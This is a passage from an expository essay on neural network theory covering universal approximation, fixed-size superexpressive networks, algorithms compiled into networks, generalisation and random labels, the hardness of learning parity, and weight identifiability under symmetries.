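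Training a small part of the hidden layer may recover most of the accuracy lost by leaving its units random. For networks in which some hidden units are trainable and the rest stay random, He and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error. In one case with five-dimensional inputs and badly matched random units, making 4.1% of the units trainable achieves 90% of the reduction in the bound that training all of them would bring. This figure describes the bound rather than measured error, but in their training experiments, with networks of up to 15 layers, making more units trainable also brought large gains at first and small ones later. Two networks can therefore have similar errors even if one had 4% of its hidden units trained on the task and the other had all of them trained.

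Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, froze the output weights too, so that only the hidden biases could change. For ReLU units, changing the biases is still enough for universal approximation with high probability. The proof again relies on finding a good small network inside a very wide random one. A sufficiently negative bias keeps a ReLU unit at zero for every input in the domain, so the biases can switch off the units that don't belong to the small network.

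Williams and colleagues tested the idea on seven image-classification tasks, including handwritten digits and clothing, using a network with 32,000 hidden units. All the tasks shared one set of random weights, and each had its own biases, so there were 32,000 trained numbers per task instead of about 25 million. Accuracy was close to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks and clearly worse on one. They also found clusters of hidden units that responded selectively to particular tasks. Everything specific to a task in this network is in which units are active and for which inputs, whereas with random features it is in the output weights.

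### Functions stored in the digits of a weight

All the networks so far get wider as the error shrinks. In 1999, Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that this isn't necessary with the right activation function. According to Yarotsky's *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021), they showed that a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy if its activation is a certain smooth, strictly increasing function with limits 0 and 1. For two inputs, the network has 15 units in the second hidden layer, each fed by six units in the first.

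The networks of Maiorov and Pinkus get their approximating power from their activation function. Maiorov and Pinkus took a countable list of functions of one variable that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous one, and joined the whole list into a single curve. An input weight and a bias select the stretch of the curve that contains the right function. Kolmogorov's theorem extends this from one variable to several. The outer function g still depends on the target, but the curve already contains a close match for it, and the weights specify where that match is.

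Such a curve is too complicated to write down, but much simpler functions have the same power if the weights hold the information instead. Take the 20-cell table for |x| and write its values one after another as the digits of a single number:

s = 0.9585756555453525150505152535455565758595

Three hidden units can read it. The first computes the number of the cell, k = ⌊10x + 10⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The second computes 100^k. The third computes ⌊s × 100^k⌋, and the output is s × 100^k minus this whole number. Multiplying by 100^k moves the decimal point to the entry for cell k, and subtracting the whole number removes the earlier entries. At x = 0.5, k is 15 and the output is 0.5565758595, which is the stored value 0.55 followed by the later entries. For −1 ≤ x < 1, the error is at most 0.06. A finer table needs more digits in s but no more units. The parity table would fit into one weight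 with 1,024 binary digits.

Yarotsky's own construction doesn't need an exponential function to move the decimal point. It also numbers the cells from 1 to N, and the stored value for cell n is the fractional part of s × aₙ, where aₙ = σ(c + wn) and σ is, for example, a sine. For a suitable w, the numbers a₁, …, a_N are rationally independent, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if all the multipliers are zero. By a classical theorem, as s runs through the real numbers, the N fractional parts then come arbitrarily close to every list of N values between 0 and 1. So for any table and any accuracy, there is a single number s that reproduces all the entries to that accuracy. Yarotsky showed that networks of a fixed size can do this with units that compute only sines and arcsines.

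*Deep Network Approximation* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021) uses a single continuous activation function, which is a triangular wave for positive z and z/(|z| + 1) for negative z. With this activation, a network with d inputs and 11 hidden layers of 36d(2d + 1) units each can approximate any continuous function on a cube to any accuracy. For ten inputs, that is 7,560 units per layer and about 1.26 million adjustable weights. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the result to approximating a sufficiently smooth function together with its slopes.

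Shen and colleagues warn that this kind of construction has a "curse of memory", because in the worst case the weights may need a precision that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *NeuronSeek* (2025) makes a similar point about the size of the weights. A weight grows as the error shrinks, so the network needs more memory even though it has no more parameters.

Any construction must store a minimum amount of information in its weights. We can put a pyramid on each of the grid's 10¹⁰ cells, zero at the edges and 0.05 high at the centre, pointing either up or down. Every choice of ups and downs gives a function with a slope limit of 1, so there are 2^(10¹⁰) such functions. A network with an error below 0.05 has the right sign at every centre, so no single setting of the weights can approximate two of these functions this closely. For a fixed architecture, the weights must therefore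 hold at least 10¹⁰ bits in total, or 1.25 gigabytes. Spread over the 1.26 million weights of Shen and colleagues, that is almost 8,000 bits per weight, while computers normally use 64 or fewer.

The usual activation functions don't allow fixed-size networks of this kind. Yarotsky proved this for most functions in practical use that have no periodic part. The output of a logistic network of a given size, for example, can only go up and down a limited number of times, whatever its weights, and ReLU networks have a similar limit on their number of linear pieces. One way around this is to supply the target function as an input. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a fixed ReLU network by Bournez and colleagues that can approximate any continuous function if it receives an encoding of that function along with the ordinary input, much as an interpreter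 runs whatever program it receives.

### Algorithms compiled into networks

A network can also carry out an ordinary algorithm step by step. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart start from a circuit in the computer science sense rather than the interpretability sense: a diagram of elementary operations, or gates, in which the results of some feed into others. They keep the wiring and replace each gate with a small ReLU network that does the same job. The resulting network has roughly the same shape as the diagram, and its number of units grows with the number of gates.

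For parity, one suitable gate is exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Two ReLU units can compute it:

a xor b = ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1)

A chain of nine of these gates computes the parity of ten bits with 18 hidden units. Each gate combines the result so far with the next input, so the sum it outputs is the parity of the inputs up to that point. The units in the counting network instead encode whether the total number of ones has passed some value, and no running parity appears in that network. Both networks are well organised and correct on all 1,024 inputs, but they run different algorithms.

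Finding shortest routes is a larger example. Suppose we know the lengths of the direct roads between ten towns and want the shortest distance between every pair. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm goes through the towns one at a time and checks, for each pair, whether a detour through that town would be shorter than the best route so far. If a is the current distance and b + c is the length of the detour, the new distance is

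min(a, b + c) = a − ReLU(a − b − c).

One ReLU unit per check is enough if connections may skip layers, so the network needs at most 1,000 hidden units. Each unit's activity is the distance that a particular detour saves. A lookup table that divides each of the 45 road lengths into ten intervals would have 10⁴⁵ cells.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), by Kratsios and colleagues, extends the method to other architectures and to further operations, such as division, square roots and numerical procedures like Newton–Raphson root finding. Kratsios and colleagues argue that approximation theory has measured the difficulty of a function too narrowly, by its smoothness. By one standard measure, the square root on [0, 1] is as rough as a typical path of Brownian motion, the jittery random movement of a particle. The usual theory therefore predicts the same network size for both,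 on the order of 1/ε² units for an error of ε. A network compiled from an algorithm for the square root needs only on the order of 1/ε units.

The 2025 paper concludes that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". Like the 1989 theorem, the theorem behind this conclusion proves that a network exists, and here a person supplies the algorithm. The theorem applies to every algorithm for a given function, including looking up answers in a table, which compiles to a lookup-table network. So the method shows that if a function has an organised algorithm, an organised network can compute it, and so can many other networks.

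### Does limited size force organisation?

One objection to the lookup-table example is that nobody can build a network with 10⁴⁵ units, so a network that computes shortest routes with a thousand units must use some structure in the problem. On this view, the theorem permits disorganised networks only because it puts no limit on their size.

Barron's theorem of 1993 bears on this, since it gives a class of functions for which fairly small networks are enough. It treats a function as a mixture of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω, whose direction is the direction of the wave and whose length measures how fast it oscillates, and an amplitude |f̂(ω)| given by the Fourier transform. Barron's condition is that

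C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, which requires fast waves to have small amplitudes. On a ball of radius 1, some network with n sigmoidal units then has a mean squared error of at most 4C²/n, for any distribution of inputs in the ball. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, though it can affect C. For the bell-shaped function exp(−π|x|²) with d inputs, Zhao calculates that C is at most √(2πd). With ten inputs, about 100,000 units are therefore enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.05. This is a weaker guarantee than the grid's, which limits the error at every point, but the grid had ten billion cells. Many continuous functions have an infinite C, and for them the theorem promises nothing.

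Barron's networks need relatively few units, but the proof gives no reason to expect the networks to be organised. As Zhao presents it, the first step writes the target as a weighted mixture of infinitely many threshold units. The second step draws n units at random from this mixture and averages them. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and at least one possible draw must have an error no larger than expected. Unlike the random features above, these units come from a distribution made for the target. But each unit in the hidden layer is still drawn independently, and none uses another's output.

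Depth gives the reply more support. Consider

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1, the graph of T is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. T folds the interval in half, since x and 1 − x give the same value. Each application of T makes another fold and doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so ten applications produce 1,024 pieces. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each, 20 units in total, can compute this function. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one corner to the graph. The 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 corners, so such a network must have at least 1,023 hidden units to compute the same function.

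This count is for exact computation, but Matus Telgarsky proved that approximation is also hard. In Zhao's version, the target is the tent map applied L² + 2 times, for any sufficiently large L. A ReLU network whose depth and number of units grow in proportion to L² computes it exactly, but every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L units has an average error of at least 1/32.

Results of this kind do constrain a network's structure. A ReLU network that computes the tenfold tent map with far fewer than 1,023 units must have several layers, and the later layers must use what the earlier ones computed. But the tent map was chosen to show the advantage of depth. For parity, the shallower network is smaller, since the single-layer counting network has 10 units and the chain of gates has 18. The result also depends on the activation function. A single triangular-wave unit of the kind Shen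 and colleagues use, with an input weight of 1,024, computes the tenfold tent map exactly on [0, 1].

A more general account of why depth helps is compositional sparsity, the idea that useful functions are often built from simpler functions of only a few variables each. Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two, using seven two-variable functions in all. If each has a slope limit of 1, the errors of the three levels at most add up, so for a total error of 0.05 each level may have an error of 0.05/3. Lookup tables for the seven functions then need 30 cells per axis, or 900 per function and 6,300 in all. A single table for eight inputs with the same total error would need 10⁸ cells. This reduction depends on the target having such a structure and on the network's builder knowing it, and each of the seven parts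 can still be a lookup table internally.

The reply depends on the opposite inference, from a small network to an organised one, and the digit-storing networks show that having few units doesn't support it. The architecture of Shen and colleagues for ten inputs has about 83,000 units, and with suitable weights it can approximate any continuous function, including one that passes through ten billion random values. So for that activation function, limiting a network to 83,000 units doesn't rule out any continuous target, however irregular. ReLU networks can't match this at a fixed size, but they can do something similar if their depth can grow. Kratsios and colleagues describe a technique called bit-encoding, which achieves better approximation rates than any linear method, using networks that get deeper as the required accuracy increases.

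A limit on the total number of bits in the weights is a better basis for the argument. By the pyramid count, a network with fewer than 10¹⁰ bits cannot hold an arbitrary table of 10¹⁰ signs. If it gets every sign right, the target must have some regularity, and the network must exploit it. The reply is correct up to this point, but the limit doesn't determine which regularity the network exploits or how its parts are arranged, since the counting network and the chain of gates are both far smaller than the parity table of 1,024 answers.

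The limit also matters less in practice because real networks have to fit a set of training examples, which is much smaller than the set of all possible inputs. The fully trained comparison network of Williams and colleagues had about 25 million weights, or 800 million bits at the common precision of 32 bits per weight. One of its tasks was to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, which has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so the correct labels take about 200,000 bits to write down. A network of this size has far too few bits to store a separate answer for every possible image, but enough to store the training labels thousands of times.

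## Can a network learn every function it can represent?

Hornik and colleagues blamed some failures on "inadequate learning", which can have several causes, each with its own remedy. Statisticians distinguish these causes by splitting a trained network's error into parts.

### Three sources of error

Let L(f) be the average loss of a function f over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and let L* be the lowest value that any function achieves. For a given architecture, f_best is the network with the lowest average loss over all inputs, f_fit is the network with the lowest average loss on the training examples, and f_trained is the network that training returns. Then

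L(f_trained) − L* = [L(f_best) − L*] + [L(f_fit) − L(f_best)] + [L(f_trained) − L(f_fit)].

The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

Approximation, estimation and optimisation error can all occur when a network learns |x| on [−1, 1], measured by mean squared error over evenly spread inputs. A network with one hidden layer and activation function z² can only compute quadratics, and the best quadratic has an error of 1/192. This is approximation error, which no amount of data or training reduces. A network with two ReLU units has no approximation error, since network A computes |x| exactly. But if the only training examples are at x = −1 and x = 1, the constant function 1 fits them as well as A does, and its error over the interval is 1/3, all of it estimation error. The ReLU network whose two units both started inactive got stuck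 at an error of 1/12 even with plenty of data, which is optimisation error.

The 1989 theorem bounds only the approximation error, which extra hidden units can make as small as desired. Extra units can also increase the estimation error, because a larger class of networks contains more functions that fit the same examples.

### How much data a network needs

Halbert White, who proved the 1989 theorem with two co-authors, dealt with estimation error a year later in *Connectionist nonparametric regression* (White 1990). He used Ulf Grenander's method of sieves, which the 1989 paper had already named as the tool. A sieve is a sequence of function classes that get larger as the number of examples grows. White used networks as the sieve and proved that they converge on the target, provided that the number of hidden units grows at the right rate with the data.

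The rate matters because n hidden units can fit n noisy data points exactly. Fischer, describing White's set-up, writes each output as g(x) + ε, where ε is a random error that averages zero for every x. A network with as many units as examples could reproduce every ε, and would then be wrong at the training points however much data arrived. If the number of units grows without limit but slowly enough, the approximation error and the estimation error both go to zero. *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks* adds bounds on the two errors to find how fast this happens for smooth targets.

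White's theorem is about the network that fits the data best among all networks of the permitted size. It doesn't include a method for finding this network, so in effect it assumes that the optimisation error is zero. It also proves convergence only in the limit, which doesn't determine how many examples a given accuracy requires.

That number can be enormous even for a function that a small network computes. For ten inputs between 0 and 1, take

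f(x) = ReLU(1 − 2(|x₁ − ½| + … + |x₁₀ − ½|)).

With two ReLU units for each absolute value, this takes 21 units. The function is 1 at the centre of the cube and 0 outside a diamond-shaped region around the centre. That region fills 1/10! of the cube's volume, or about one part in 3.6 million. A million random examples have a 76% chance of missing it altogether. Every example then has the value 0, so nothing in the data distinguishes f from the zero function.

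*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn functions that networks can approximate well. It considers all functions that networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α). If α is 10, doubling the size of the network cuts the error by a factor of about 1,000. But however large α is, any algorithm that works from sampled values needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples to guarantee an error below ε at every point, where d is the number of inputs. For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of ten billion samples. With polynomials, by contrast, the best sampling methods achieve the full approximation rate.

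The gap is smaller for the average error than for the error at the worst point. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner proved in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) that over such a class the root-mean-square error can't fall faster than roughly N^(−(1/2 + 1/d)) with N samples, again however large α is. With 100 inputs, a tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore takes at least about 90 times as many samples. The 2021 bound did not rule out a method that needed fewer than five times as many.

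These bounds apply to a learner who knows only that some network approximates the target well. A learner who knows more about the target, for example that it has no narrow spikes, may need far fewer samples. In practice, this extra knowledge must come from the inductive bias of the architecture and the training method.

### Networks that fit random labels

Classical statistics tries to control estimation error by limiting the class of functions. The main measure of a class is its capacity, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit any possible set of examples. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a central theorem guarantees that with enough data, training error is close to the error on new inputs for every function in the class, if and only if the capacity is finite. This guarantee is stronger for classes with lower capacity.

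In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain the success of real networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained the same architectures on the same photographs with random labels, keeping the training settings unchanged. The accuracies below, in per cent, are from training without weight decay or random cropping.

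| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

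On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks also fitted labels to images of pure noise.

No function can predict random labels with more than about 10% accuracy, so a test accuracy of about 10% on them isn't a failure of the network. Its training accuracy, however, was 90 percentage points higher. A guarantee based only on the architecture and the number of examples would hold for both random and true labels. It would therefore have to allow a 90-point gap on the true labels too, and could not explain why Inception's gap there was only 14 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual capacity measures give only trivial bounds for such networks. Explicit regularisation did not explain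 the small gap either, since Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping and 89.05% with both.

They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any labels to any n points with d coordinates. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes a little over 100,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the networks in the table. The construction resembles the one in Theorem 2.5 of the 1989 paper.

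When many networks fit the data perfectly, f_fit is not unique, and the error on new inputs depends on which of them training selects. Many researchers now explain good generalisation by a preference for simple functions among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of functions with generalisation. The new accounts instead define simplicity as a property of the individual function, such as small weights or a short description. No theorem connects these properties with generalisation in the same way, so the claim that they help is a substantive assumption about the targets that occur in practice, though it may well be true.

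### Finding the weights

Zhang and colleagues' networks reached almost perfect training accuracy, but for some small networks it is hard even to tell whether perfect accuracy is possible. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) considered networks of threshold units with any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. The task is to decide whether any weights make such a network correct on every example in a given list. This problem is NP-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time only if P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For a single threshold unit, linear programming solves the same problem in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest left sigmoid units as an open problem, and later researchers proved similar results for some continuous activation functions.

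The difficulty comes from the fixed size of the network. Blum and Rivest suggested that choosing a suitable network for the problem was important. With as many hidden units as examples, a perfect fit is easy to find, either by the construction in Theorem 2.5 or with random hidden units, so anyone who only wants to fit the training examples can avoid the hard problem by making the network wider. But the resulting network may be little better than a lookup table, so widening it doesn't help with targets for which fitting the examples is the easy part.

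### Parity

In a harder version of the previous section's ten-bit parity problem, the learner doesn't know which bits count. Someone picks one of the 2^d subsets of the d input bits at random. Each example is a random string of d bits, labelled 1 if the number of ones in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd.

The counting network can represent the target with at most d threshold units if its weights on the irrelevant bits are set to zero. A learner who knows that the target is a parity also needs few examples, because each one gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. With d = 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the subset with more than 99.9% probability, and Gaussian elimination finds it in a fraction of a second.

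In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on this task using one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d rose. Around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

This is because the gradient hardly depends on the target. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the label and g(x) the derivative of p(x) with respect to one weight. With the loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is the average of p(x)g(x) minus the average of h(x)g(x). Only the second average, the correlation between h and g, depends on which parity is the target.

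Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. This makes the 2^d parities a set of perpendicular unit vectors in the space of functions on d bits, which has 2^d dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all the parities add up to the average of g(x)². If the target is a random parity, the expected square of the correlation is therefore the average of g(x)² divided by 2^d. Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

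variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² is an upper bound on the sum, over all weights, of the average of g(x)².

For d = 50, 1/2^d is about 10^(−15). Since the variance is a squared quantity, the gradient typically changes by about 3 × 10^(−8) times G from one target to another. A gradient estimated from m examples has a random error on the order of G/√m, so each step needs about 10^15 examples for this change to be as large as the error. Extra layers or units don't help, because the bound holds for any differentiable network, and G would have to be extremely large to compensate. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis to classes of targets that are only almost pairwise independent.

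The bound does not rule out every use of gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at each step, can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are carefully designed. The same starting weights work for every parity. With one example per step, the random error that looked like noise above contains all the information in that example, and the starting weights are designed so that the network uses it. This is closer to programming a learning algorithm into a network than to ordinary training.

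### When simpler models can't make a start

Parity is hard because there are so many possible targets, but gradient descent can also fail when there is only one. If we apply the tent map of the previous section n times and replace the result with 1 if it is above ½ and −1 otherwise, we get a function that changes sign about 2^n times on the interval from 0 to 1. A network with about n layers can represent it. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent from standard starting weights fails to learn a function that is essentially this one.

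Their general theorem uses a very weak notion of approximation. A class of networks "weakly approximates" a family of targets, indexed by n, if for each target some network in the class beats the constant output 0 by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially as n grows. If networks with two hidden layers can't weakly approximate the family, gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress in a polynomial number of steps, even if the deep network can represent the target exactly.

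The proof again uses the correlation between the target and the derivative g. Near standard starting weights, g changes only gradually with the input, and a network with two hidden layers can approximate any such function. If g correlated noticeably with the target, the network approximating g would too, and would therefore weakly approximate the target. No network with two hidden layers does, so the correlation must be tiny for every weight. The loss is then almost flat around the starting point, and the weights barely move. For example, if the target alternates between 1 and −1 on 2^30 equal intervals, the contributions to the correlation from neighbouring intervals almost cancel. If g has a slope of at most 1, the correlation is less than 10^(−9).

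The theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all inputs rather than estimated from examples, and treats the number of inputs as fixed. It covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, although Malach and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU.

Their second theorem concerns statistical-query algorithms, a broad family that includes gradient descent with approximate gradients. These algorithms can query only averages over the data, such as the average of the label times the third input, and the answers may be off by a small amount. According to the theorem, an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do slightly better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if some model with a polynomial number of fixed features, in which only the output weights vary, weakly approximates the class. No such features exist for parities. If a feature's values lie between −1 and 1, its squared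 correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1, so a modest number of features can have a noticeable correlation with only a tiny fraction of the parities.

Gradient descent therefore can't learn some of the most extreme examples of functions that need deep networks. Depth can still be useful, because a target may be easy to approximate weakly with a shallow network and still need a deep one for high accuracy. Malach and colleagues point to several known examples that seem to be of this kind and leave open whether deeper networks can learn them to arbitrary accuracy.

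### How much of this matters in practice

Some of these results describe only the worst case. Blum and Rivest's theorem is compatible with most training sets being easy, and the sampling bounds hold for the hardest functions in a very large class. The parity bound, however, is an average over all subsets, so it applies to typical ones. The difficulty still depends on how many uncorrelated targets there are. If the learner knows that only two of the 50 bits matter, there are 1,225 candidates instead of 10^15, and the bound on the variance rises from about 10^(−15)G² to about 10^(−3)G². Whether practical tasks more closely resemble parity on two bits or on 25 is an empirical question, and the success of gradient descent on images and text suggests that many of them have a structure it can find step by step.

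Another reply is that optimisation is rarely the obstacle, because wide networks usually fit their training data, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. This answers Blum and Rivest's result but not the parity results. A wide enough network can memorise 10,000 examples of a 50-bit parity and still do no better than chance on new strings, since the examples cover a negligible fraction of the 10^15 possible inputs.

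The most constructive reply is to change the training data. Suppose each example also includes the running parities, which are the parities of the relevant bits among the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. Each running parity differs from the one before only if the next bit is in the relevant subset and equals 1. The learner therefore only has to decide, for each bit in turn, whether it belongs to the subset. For d = 50, this replaces one choice among about 10^15 possibilities with 50 choices between two, and the bound on the gradient no longer implies that the signal is small.

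Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Each input was a set of k images, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down, and the target was the parity of the number of lines sloping down. One part of the network processed each image separately and passed a single number to a second part, which combined the k numbers. When training used only the final answer, the network learned much more slowly as k grew, and eventually made no progress. When training also used the correct slope for each image, the network learned much faster, even though the researchers trained it for only 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for the network that received only the final answer.

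The extra labels also affect the internal organisation, because the person who supplied them decided that the number passed between the two parts should encode the slope.

This is consistent with the first section, where all 30 recurrent networks learned parity. Their task was the parity of all the bits, so there was no hidden subset to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also note that a suitable recurrent network can learn this version of parity.

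### The theorem in arguments about AI

People cite universal approximation both for and against large claims about neural networks. Those who cite it in favour treat intelligent behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs and conclude that a large enough network can produce it. The wording of the early papers may have encouraged this reading. Hornik wrote in his 1991 abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", although the theorem behind that sentence is about approximation. White subtitled his paper "Multilayer feedforward networks can learn arbitrary mappings", which is true if learning means finding the best fit to ever more data.

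Berzal is more cautious, holding that the theorems mathematically justify regarding networks as powerful enough to model complex phenomena but guarantee nothing about efficiency, training or generalisation. For large networks with a hidden layer, the theorems do rule out the kind of objection that Minsky and Papert raised to simpler networks.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible and reply to opponents who cite universal approximation. They concede that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but object that the theorem proves only that an approximating network exists, covers only compact domains, and assumes there is a stable function to approximate.

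The existence of a network that represents a function doesn't imply that the function can be learned, as parity shows. The restriction to compact domains matters less, because a language model that takes a limited number of words from a fixed vocabulary has only finitely many possible inputs, and a corollary in the 1989 paper covers that case.

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so past data never come from the same distribution as future data. White's guarantee allows for randomness, since his networks converge on the average output for each input, but it requires the relation between inputs and outputs to stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that universal approximation can't rebut them here. But their conclusion that learning will fail needs much more than the absence of a guarantee. The changes may be small,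 or the network may have learned something that stays true despite them. Some targets, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid, don't change at all.

What networks have learned is better evidence than the theorem, whether for or against. Landgrebe and Smith discount that evidence because of flaws in the tests. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had seen some solutions during training. Seeing solutions raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it.

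### What successful learning leaves open

Suppose training succeeds completely and all three errors are zero. The binary network, the counting network and the chain of gates from the previous section all meet this condition for parity on ten bits. The error split can't distinguish them, because each of its terms depends only on a network's outputs. More data doesn't help distinguish them if they already agree on every input that can occur.

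Statisticians who build on White's work face the same limit. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) estimates the function rather than the weights, because the weights are unidentifiable and it is therefore difficult to prove anything about where they end up as the data grow. Its convergence guarantees apply only to the function.

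## How can two networks compute the same function and differ inside?

A function can't determine a network's weights exactly, partly for a trivial reason. As with network A in the first section, two units in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their weights and biases, without changing the output. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry.

Every feedforward network has this symmetry, and the activation function can add others. Tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a rescaling symmetry for ReLU. Because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its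 outgoing weights by α without changing the output. Convolutional layers and residual blocks, two common parts of image classifiers, also have reordering and rescaling symmetries, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) illustrates.

Reordering and sign flips preserve all distances between hidden representations, but rescaling doesn't. Network A from the first section computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If we multiply the first unit's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the hidden representation of 0.5 is at distance 5 from that of 0, while that of −0.5 is still at distance 0.5. The network still splits the input by sign and adds the two magnitudes, so a comparison based on distances would register a difference even though the algorithm is the same.

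### How far the function determines the weights

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of most tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for one input and h hidden units,

f(x) = d + a₁tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

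Such a network is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some output weight a_i is zero, so the unit has no effect
- some input weight b_i is zero, so the unit is constant and the output bias can replace it
- two units have the same input weight and bias, so one unit can do the work of both
- one unit's input weight and bias are the negatives of another's, so the two can again merge

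Sussmann proved that these are the only ways in which a network can have more units than its function needs. He also proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function on the whole real line if and only if reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. An irreducible network with three units has 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 choices of sign, so exactly 48 settings of its ten weights compute the same function. With ten units there are about 3.7 billion. The theorem carries over to logistic units, because the logistic function is ½ + ½tanh(z/2).

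Letting x be a complex number shows why there are no others. The unit tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at certain points, and the nearest ones to the real line are x = −c/b ± iπ/(2b). Suppose two irreducible networks compute the same function, so that their difference is zero everywhere. Subtract one from the other and cancel the units that match. If any units are left over, the steepest one, with the largest |b|, has infinities closer to the real line than those of any less steep unit, and any equally steep unit has its infinities somewhere else. Nothing can cancel the steepest unit's nearest infinities, so the difference can be zero everywhere only if no units are left over.

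*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. It requires all weights and biases to be nonzero, no two biases in a layer to have the same absolute value, and the ratios between certain weights not to be simple fractions. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability 1. When they hold, the function determines even the number of layers and the number of units in each. "For neural networks, function determines form", by Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag, appeared the same year.

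The theorems assume that the two networks agree on every real input. The binary and counting networks in the parity example agree only on the 1,024 inputs that can occur, so they can be very different inside without contradicting the theorems. Agreement on a limited set of inputs is a much weaker constraint. For example, requiring a network with three tanh units to match another on five inputs gives five equations for its ten weights, which typically leaves a five-dimensional family of solutions.

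The theorems also assume that the functions are exactly equal. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, give an example that shows how much depends on this. Let ρ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), the ramp from 0 to 1 in the second section. Then

ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1) for every x,

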